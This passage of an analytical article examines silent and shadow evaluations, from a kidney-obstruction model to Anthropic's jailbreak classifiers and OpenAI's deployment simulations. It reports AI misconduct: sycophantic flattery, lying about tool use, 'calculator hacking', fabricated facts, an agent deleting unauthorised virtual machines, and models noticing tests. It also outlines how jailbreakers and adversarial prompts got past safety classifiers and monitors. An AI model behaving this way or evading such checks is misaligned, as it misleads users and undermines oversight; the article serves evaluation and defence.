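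The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average against 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But when the researchers gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, the AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

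The researchers had used the first silent trial to repair the model, so good results on the same patients would have been weak evidence that the repair worked. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 new records from 202 patients.

| Test | Records | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
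| First silent trial, original model | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, images converted | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

(The last two rows are for the version that also used age and side.)

The repaired model still produced many false alarms. Of the 711 records in the second trial, 75 were of obstructed kidneys. At the reported rates, the model would have flagged about 73 of them along with about 293 unobstructed kidneys, a precision of 20%. Whether that is useful depends on what a doctor does with a flag, since a closer look at the next scan takes little effort but an unnecessary catheter or operation could harm the patient.

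Kwong and colleagues also checked the results by sex, affected side, ultrasound machine and postal code, and concluded that the model was safe for every group because it caught more than 90% of obstructions in each. Some groups were too small to support that conclusion. The second trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. The model flagged all six, but it would have about a 5% chance of doing so even if its true detection rate were only 61%. The researchers also wrote that the model correctly left more than half of unobstructed kidneys unflagged in every group, but their table gives 48% for patients with hydronephrosis on the left.

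Hiding the predictions kept them from influencing the outcomes. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery to relieve an obstruction. If surgeons had seen a high score, some might have operated because of it, and the prediction would then have counted as correct. But this definition assumes that the surgeons' decisions were right, much as Tesla's comparison does with drivers' decisions. The silent trial also couldn't show whether surgeons would make better decisions with the scores, or whether fewer infants would have invasive tests.

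Hospitals still run silent trials in 2026, and use them for more than measuring accuracy. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation of software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. Staff hid the software's results from radiologists and later used them to choose settings and prepare a formal safety case. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends silent evaluation before any clinical use, as well as checks across groups of patients and tests on difficult images, such as those distorted by metal implants.

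There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. A review led by Adelaide University researchers found that methods and measures varied greatly. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that some trials used measures with no clinical value, while others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, also concluded that silent evaluation was useful but not yet standardised. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the Adelaide review, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

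Even a well-run silent trial does not show whether patients benefit. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends using silent trials and off-policy evaluation to prepare for prospective studies, ideally randomised ones, in which the model's output can affect care. Such studies remain rare. An analysis of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration found that researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, and that only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials (HealthDay, 2026).

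## Classifiers tested on chatbot traffic, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, has run a classifier silently on live traffic, much as hospitals hid a model's predictions from doctors. The classifier looks for conversations that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, but some users get around this training with prompts called "jailbreaks". Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject, because a novice would need help with many steps to make a weapon.

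### A classifier on each side of the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier that reads the user's message and an output classifier that reads Claude's reply as Claude writes it. Both are language models trained on artificial examples. To make the examples, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language, and had another model generate conversations about each topic. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, while purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.

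The output classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts off the reply if the score passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading before Claude has finished, but the classifier has many chances to make a mistake in a long reply. Replies in a sample of Claude's traffic averaged about 600 tokens. If each token had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, the classifier would cut off about 0.6% of harmless replies.

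Almost everyone whose messages these classifiers screen has no interest in weapons, so the flag rate on ordinary traffic largely determines whether a company can use them. The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which Sharma and colleagues called impractically high. They then added many more permitted topics to the constitution, adjusted the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. An improved version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on similar traffic. A separate version covering only chemical weapons increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

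An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some users, so a chemist could find the system unusable while most other customers never notice it. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, the chemical-weapons version blocked 3.4% that Claude itself had not refused. It wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science test.

### What the 0.38% measured

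Anthropic's publications describe the 0.38% figure differently. Sharma and colleagues call it an absolute increase in refusals. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that the increase was not statistically significant. A later paper calls it a refusal rate and compares it directly with a flag rate.

The figure comes from 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai traffic. The classifiers ran on stored conversations, so this is a replay result. An increase of 0.38 percentage points corresponds to about 19 extra refusals.

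Whether 19 extra refusals are statistically significant depends on how the two refusal rates are compared. Suppose the unguarded model refused 1% of conversations and the guarded one 1.38%. If the two rates came from separate samples of 5,000, the margin of error on the difference would be:

```
1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 5,000 + 0.0138 × 0.9862 / 5,000) ≈ 0.42 percentage points
```

The increase could then be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.8 points, so it would not be significant.

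But the classifiers can only add refusals, since they never make Claude answer a request it has refused. If the researchers calculated both rates from the same replies, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals, and only the size of the increase in the wider traffic is uncertain. In that case, treating the 19 as a simple proportion of 5,000 gives a 95% interval of about 0.21% to 0.55%, or 2,100 to 5,500 more blocked conversations per million. So "not statistically significant" does not mean that the classifiers added no refusals.

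### A cheap check before an expensive one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the original two classifiers, which checked messages and replies separately. Attackers had learned to get past them with messages or replies that looked harmless on their own. The researchers replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. This worked better against attacks but cost about 50% more to run.

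To reduce the cost, the final system checks traffic in two stages:

1. A linear probe monitors every exchange. It calculates a weighted sum of the numbers that Claude already produces internally as it writes, so it needs almost no extra computing.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, and blocks the reply if the result is too high.

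The probe can't block anything by itself, so its false alarms use computing time but don't affect users. The researchers could therefore set it to escalate far more exchanges than they would be willing to refuse. They also trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one misleading word would be less likely to trigger it.

The researchers ran this system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The system used about one-fortieth of the computing needed to run the exchange classifier on all traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to serve the larger Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

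Cunningham and colleagues give the dates of the trial but not the number of queries. Sampling error is probably still small. Even with only 100,000 queries, the flag rate would be between about 0.036% and 0.064%, and a month of traffic to a popular chatbot should contain many more. It is less certain that one December, with its holidays, represents the rest of the year.

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, and some of the flagged ones may have been real attacks. The flag rate is still an upper limit on false blocks, because even if every flag was wrong, false blocks would be only 0.05% of traffic. An operator can get this limit from a shadow log without human review.

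The announcement also claims an 87% drop from the original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% is an increase in refusals, measured over conversations, and the 0.05% is a flag rate, measured over queries. If a typical conversation contained four queries and the classifier flagged only one of them, 0.38% of conversations would be about 0.1% of queries. The version behind the 0.38% figure also covered only chemical weapons. The paper's comparison of four systems gives a smaller drop.

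| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Refusal rate on production traffic | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

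On these figures, the final system refused about a third less traffic than the older design, but slightly more than the two systems in between. The comparison is imperfect because the systems guarded different versions of Claude. According to a caption, the rates are from the first week after deployment, but the text describes a month-long shadow trial for the final system. The reduction in computing is much larger and clearer than the reduction in refusals.

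### Protection has to be measured separately

The shadow trial provides almost no evidence of how many attacks the system would stop. Serious attempts to get help with weapons are so rare that a classifier could miss most of them without visibly changing its flag rate, as in the first section's example. Anthropic's evidence that the system stops attacks comes from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break it.

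Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get the final system to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The red-teamers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

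Cunningham and colleagues report that one vulnerability in 198,000 queries was the lowest rate among the systems they tested. But one vulnerability is too few to establish an improvement over the older design. At the older design's rate, that many queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation treats the queries as independent, which attacks often are not. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

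Red-teaming results depend on who takes part. Participants in a paid public programme tested the two-stage system without a probe and found no universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Evidence of how many attacks a classifier stops and how many legitimate users it blocks has to come from the same system, because lowering the threshold increases both. In 2025, the two kinds of evidence mostly came from different versions.

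| Version | Evidence from ordinary traffic | Evidence from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 44% refused | More than 3,000 hours of red-teaming; no universal jailbreak |
| Improved version, 2025 | About 1.74% false positives | Attacks that red-teamers had aimed at the prototype |
| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | Refusals up 0.38 points | Artificially generated attacks; about 95% refused |
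| Final system with a probe, 2026 | 0.05% flagged in shadow mode | An estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming; one high-risk vulnerability |

The prototype's good red-teaming result was therefore weak evidence for the versions people could use. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that red-teamers had not specifically targeted the improved version. The 2026 paper is more convincing because it reports both a low flag rate and extensive human red-teaming for the final system.

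### Attackers change their methods after promotion

While a policy is in shadow mode, an attacker whose method works has no reason to change it. The policy may flag the attack every time. Once the policy is enforced, the attack fails and the attacker tries something else. Attackers designed the attacks in the shadow log to get past the safeguards already in force, so the catch rate in the log may be much higher than the rate after enforcement begins.

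Even a classifier that stops 95% of attempts may fail against someone who keeps trying, as with the retried card payments in the previous section. An attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer attempts than one who retries at random.

Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 gives some idea of how attackers learn. Anthropic invited people to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude guarded by the new classifiers. According to Anthropic, 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak, which an evaluation ending on the fifth day would have missed.

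The demonstration was easier for attackers than real use in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could look for users who repeatedly trigger them, investigate those accounts and update the classifiers. Attackers learn from enforcement, but the operator also learns things from their failed attempts that it would not learn in a shadow period.

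Enforcement can also fail even when the classifier is right. During the prototype's red-teaming, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. A shadow trial couldn't have revealed this error, because in shadow mode every reply continues to the end.

Even without such an error, a reply may already contain harmful details when the classifier stops it. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 replies to attacks. They cut off each reply that the output classifier flagged at the point where the classifier's score passed the threshold. In 117 cases, the part a user would have seen was still harmful. All 117 would appear as successes in a shadow log that recorded only "block" or "allow".

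Anthropic expects testing to continue after promotion. In a report on the safeguards it uses to limit help with weapons, it wrote that it expected new vulnerabilities to emerge and planned to keep improving the safeguards based on real-world experience.

### A second classifier that stays silent

An attack that fools a classifier looks like ordinary traffic in that classifier's log. One way to detect it is to keep a second classifier running silently after promoting the first, and to treat disagreement between them as a warning. The silent classifier doesn't block anything, so attackers get no direct feedback from it.

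Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether disagreement between two safety classifiers can reveal prompts altered to fool one of them. An automated attack altered 100 harmful prompts to make a small classifier score them as safe, and 49 ended with a safe score. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, then scored the same 49 prompts and disagreed with the small classifier enough to raise an alarm on 37 (75.5%). When Leong instead added random text of the same length to the prompts, the alarm rate was 12.2%, so the alarm was responding to more than strange-looking text.

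The best single companion, a classifier of the same type as the target, flagged 46 of the 49. Leong found no clear benefit from choosing one with a different architecture. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. The studies used different models and attacks, so an operator would need to test the pair it planned to use.

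These alarms are too imprecise to act on individually. Leong set the threshold so that about 5% of clean inputs would exceed it, or 50,000 false alarms in a million requests. An operator could instead watch for a rise in the total. Ten thousand clean requests would produce about 500 alarms, give or take 43. At the detection rate for Llama Guard 3, about 60 successful attacks in those 10,000 requests would push the total above that range. An operator tracking disagreement could therefore notice a popular new jailbreak but would probably miss one careful attacker.

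GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, did better as the silent classifier under a different alarm rule. It flagged 83.7% of the 49 prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. That is 7,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts, 14 times the rate of flags in Anthropic's shadow trial. Users wouldn't notice them, but someone would have to review a sample, within any privacy limits on reading conversations.

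The method works less well against an attacker who knows about the second classifier. In one test, the attacker had full access to two closely related classifiers and tried to fool both. The attack succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as harmful. In another test, the attacker tried to fool the target classifier while keeping the two scores close. The attack failed on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of classifiers, but on only 3 of 10 with another pair.

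A silent classifier can also fail unnoticed, because no user will complain. Leong asked three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, for a safety score within 16 tokens. They used up the tokens before answering, and none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. Software that replaced the empty answer with a default score would still have recorded a result. Operators should log such cases as failures, as they should when a firewall rule times out.

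Leong's results warrant some caution. The preprint has a single author and lists nineteen corrections to its previous version. Several of the experiments were much smaller than planned, and none used live traffic.

### Watching for a change in the scores

Operators can also monitor one classifier's scores for signs that its traffic has changed. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. In 800 simulated tests, the traffic switched from harmless prompts to a new and mostly harmful set. In 86.8% of the tests, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream with no switch. With the 100-score window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the switch on average.

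A sudden and almost complete switch is much easier to detect than a few attacks among ordinary requests. In a separate simulation, the same kind of monitor detected 80% of cases only when at least 20% of the traffic changed. Harmless variety also triggered false alarms, which rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong calibrated the monitor on one kind of benign prompt and then ran it on a mixture of sources. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%, so the reference set has to resemble the operator's own traffic.

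A classifier's own scores are least useful when an attack makes harmful requests look safe. On a small set of such attacks, monitoring those scores failed to detect a change in 38 of 40 runs.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train probes to estimate how likely each decision is to be wrong under the operator's policy, using the classifier's internal state instead of those scores. That state may contain information about a request that the final decision does not reflect. Training the probes requires labelled examples, but afterwards their estimates can raise an alarm without new labels.

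Sandoval and Topcu tested the method on Llama Guard 3 with ten simulated campaigns, each using a category of harm left out of the probes' training. After 2,000 clean items, the share of attacks rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The monitor detected every campaign in all 100 runs, at a median attack rate of 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 items would have passed through since the attacks began, including roughly 420 from the campaign. This is a useful warning of a large change, but the expected share of weapons requests in a chatbot's traffic is far below 11.5%.

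The method requires access to the classifier's internals, so it suits operators who run their own classifier. Sandoval and Topcu also note that the method can miss a change that leaves the number of suspected errors the same. After an alarm, the operator still has to find out what changed and label new examples. In their maintenance test, updating the probes restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 episodes within a fixed labelling budget. The rest needed more labels or retraining of the classifier itself.

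## Replaying real conversations through a new model, 2025 to 2026

A classifier can screen each conversation, but an AI developer must also decide whether a new model is fit to release. OpenAI got that decision wrong in April 2025, when it released a ChatGPT update that test users had liked, then withdrew it because the updated model flattered people. In 2026, OpenAI's researchers published a way to test a candidate model before release by replaying past conversations through it.

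### An update that users liked

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the company updated GPT-4o, one of its models. The new version praised users too freely, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please "sycophancy".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what each check had shown before launch. The offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who spend time talking with each model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave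 more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update.

The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. These measures record what people like at the time, and people often like agreement. OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings to the update's training rewards, so the A/B test partly measured how well training had taught the model to win approval. A larger test would have measured the same thing more precisely, but probably still would have missed the problem.

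The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers. OpenAI agreed that it should not have launched the update, and promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. But it did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless, so it is hard to judge how many good releases this rule would delay.

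### Deployment Simulation, step by step

An A/B test exposes real users to the candidate model and measures their reactions. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a method that exposes nobody and examines the candidate's replies directly. It has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it, including the old reply.
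2. The candidate model writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the graders, which are language models with fixed instructions for recognising each kind. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the real rates with the forecasts.

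For example, if a grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. If the real rate turns out to be 15 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

As defined earlier, this is a replay rather than a shadow test, because the candidate model answers stored messages. Researchers can therefore remove personal details first and test several candidates on the same conversations. Like any replay, however, the method misses newer uses of the product.

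The log also needs more interpretation than a safety policy's shadow log, because a candidate model returns text that a grader has to judge. The same graders produce both the forecast and the later check, so comparing the two can hide the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all cases in both, the forecast will look perfect even though both figures are half the true rate.

Replay shares one weakness with Tesla's shadow mode. Tesla's comparisons all started from the human driver's position on the road, and in replay each new reply follows a conversation that the old model helped to write. The simulation tests one reply at a time, so it could miss a slight tendency to flatter that grows over twenty exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

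### How good the forecasts were

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The 20 categories were 11 kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and 9 other behaviours, such as lying about the results of a tool.

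For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts after the real results were known. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts.

The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that uses conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across the three releases, 13 rates of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

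Three of the older test's six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the older test 7 times, a difference too small to prove much. Among the 14 smaller changes, the older test did slightly better, with 9 correct predictions to the simulation's 8.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are always far more common than others, so even an older model's rates correlate well with a newer model's. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

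A fairer test is whether the simulation is more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
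| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. Emotional reliance, one of the concerns OpenAI had raised about the GPT-4o update, more than doubled, although the simulation had predicted a slight fall.

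To compare the methods across all 20 categories, the researchers scored each forecast as follows:

```
score = −[ K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p) ] / N
```

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked, and K is the number the grader flagged. A lower score means the real count was less surprising given the forecast. For calculator hacking, the simulation's forecast scored about 0.0039, while using GPT-5.2's old rate as the forecast would have scored 0.0033.

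The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. A few common behaviours largely determine the average. The simulation's good result on lying about tools almost offsets its poor result on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

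Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change assumption in 8 of 11 categories. But nobody knows which categories those are until after release. Before then, a developer can only compare the forecast with the current rate. In the published figures, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

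The simulation gave a better estimate than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but this result is also fragile. With the forecasts registered before release, p was 0.13. It fell to 0.006 after the team improved the simulation, then rose to 0.047 when they corrected a mistake that had made the older test look worse. Because they found the mistake after seeing the results, they do not treat the final figure as confirmation.

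The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has less evidence behind it. Run on past data, it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That is a useful success, but it covers only one, fairly common behaviour. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. It could reliably detect only behaviours that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies, and that assumes it found every kind that appeared ten or more times in the sample.

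### Changed conversations or an unfaithful test

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real service. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through it:

```
forecast / real rate = (A / B) × (B / real rate)

A = GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast)
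B = GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations
```

The model and the test environment are the same in A and B, so the first ratio measures the effect of changed conversations. The second ratio compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures how faithful the environment is. The two errors can cancel. If changed conversations doubled the forecast and a faulty environment halved it, the forecast would be right by luck.

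Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. Engineers can fix such faults, but they cannot know in advance how people will use a new model. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, and a major new feature could change conversations much more.

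Conversations also change without a new release. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks. The researchers had sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

Developers can check the environment before release by replaying the current model's conversations through the current model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that this check on GPT-5.5 showed typical errors by a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, and GPT-5.5, so that faults affecting both models equally would cancel. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

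According to the same document, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The fifth step works only if a developer keeps its measuring method unchanged until the results arrive, or runs the old version alongside the new one.

### Imitating the results of tools

An agent's next action often depends on what a file contains or how a website responds, and one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Researchers can rarely recreate all of those files and websites as they were. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict, such as leaking or deleting data.

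Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The tool simulator had four aids:

- It could see the original task and reuse a recorded result when the new agent made the same call.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and could run some commands on it.
- It could search a database of past tool calls and their results.
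- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a model based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds adjusting the simulator to fool this judge while also strengthening the judge. In a later test with a different agent, GPT-5.6 Sol served as the judge and picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time.

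Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks through GPT-5.4 gave rates of misaligned behaviour close to the real ones. This is more direct evidence that agents misbehave equally often in replays and real use than a failure to tell the two records apart. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted an increase in actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size in its employees' real use. In one real case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work.

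The recorded task helps less when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, because the simulator then has to estimate what the real system would have returned. A new kind of harm is likely to begin with such a departure.

### Whether models recognise the test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues therefore checked whether GPT-5.2 could distinguish real conversations, simulated ones and ordinary tests. They also searched its written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test or was considering how it would be graded.

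| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classified the record as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| Its reasoning considered grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The ordinary tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions. The 5% of real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

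This experiment replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, so it could not show whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies. OpenAI's later results are reassuring on this point, since GPT-5.6 Sol very rarely reasoned about grading in the simulations, though it did so much more often in some ordinary tests.

The last two measures and several of the graders depend on the model writing down what it is considering. The grader for fabricated facts, for instance, looks for information that a model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. A fall in the rate of fabricated facts could mean that the model is more honest or that its reasoning is less revealing. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's "monitorability", or how much an observer can learn from its reasoning, has decreased since GPT-5.6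 Sol.

### Behaviour too rare to appear

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that sent 100 million replies a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur about 500 times daily.

Even a sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to produce failures, then reweighting the results, as in off-policy evaluation. This would still miss a danger that arises only when the new model performs a task nobody asked of the old one. OpenAI therefore continues to use red-teaming and tests for particular severe risks.

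### Whose conversations are missing

The ChatGPT study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, employees' conversations and the Enterprise version for companies. It also excluded Codex and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. Before the analysis, software removed account details and other identifying information, and the researchers published only totals and comparisons.

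These exclusions protect privacy, but the estimates describe only the remaining conversations. People may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, and products built through the API may use instructions that ChatGPT never would. Suppose a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies in the included traffic and 30 times per 100,000 in the excluded traffic, which makes up 40% of the total. The overall rate would be 18 per 100,000, nearly double the estimate. The overall rate could also be lower than the estimate if the behaviour were less common in the excluded traffic.

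The check after release would not reveal this gap, because it applies the same exclusions. The typical error, a factor of 1.5, therefore measures only how well the method predicts the included conversations. The Codex experiment covers one excluded product, but only for tasks from OpenAI's own employees where the researchers had a complete copy of the code.

### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT's models.

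In the main study, replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations gave estimates that were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The estimates from WildChat correctly indicated which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to choose between similar models. Replaying WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the real rate, although the conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year.

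Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it from the graders increased the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

Outsiders can also use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of its prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented scenarios. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Both methods may also mostly measure common faults, such as invented facts, rather than the severe ones that Petri targets.

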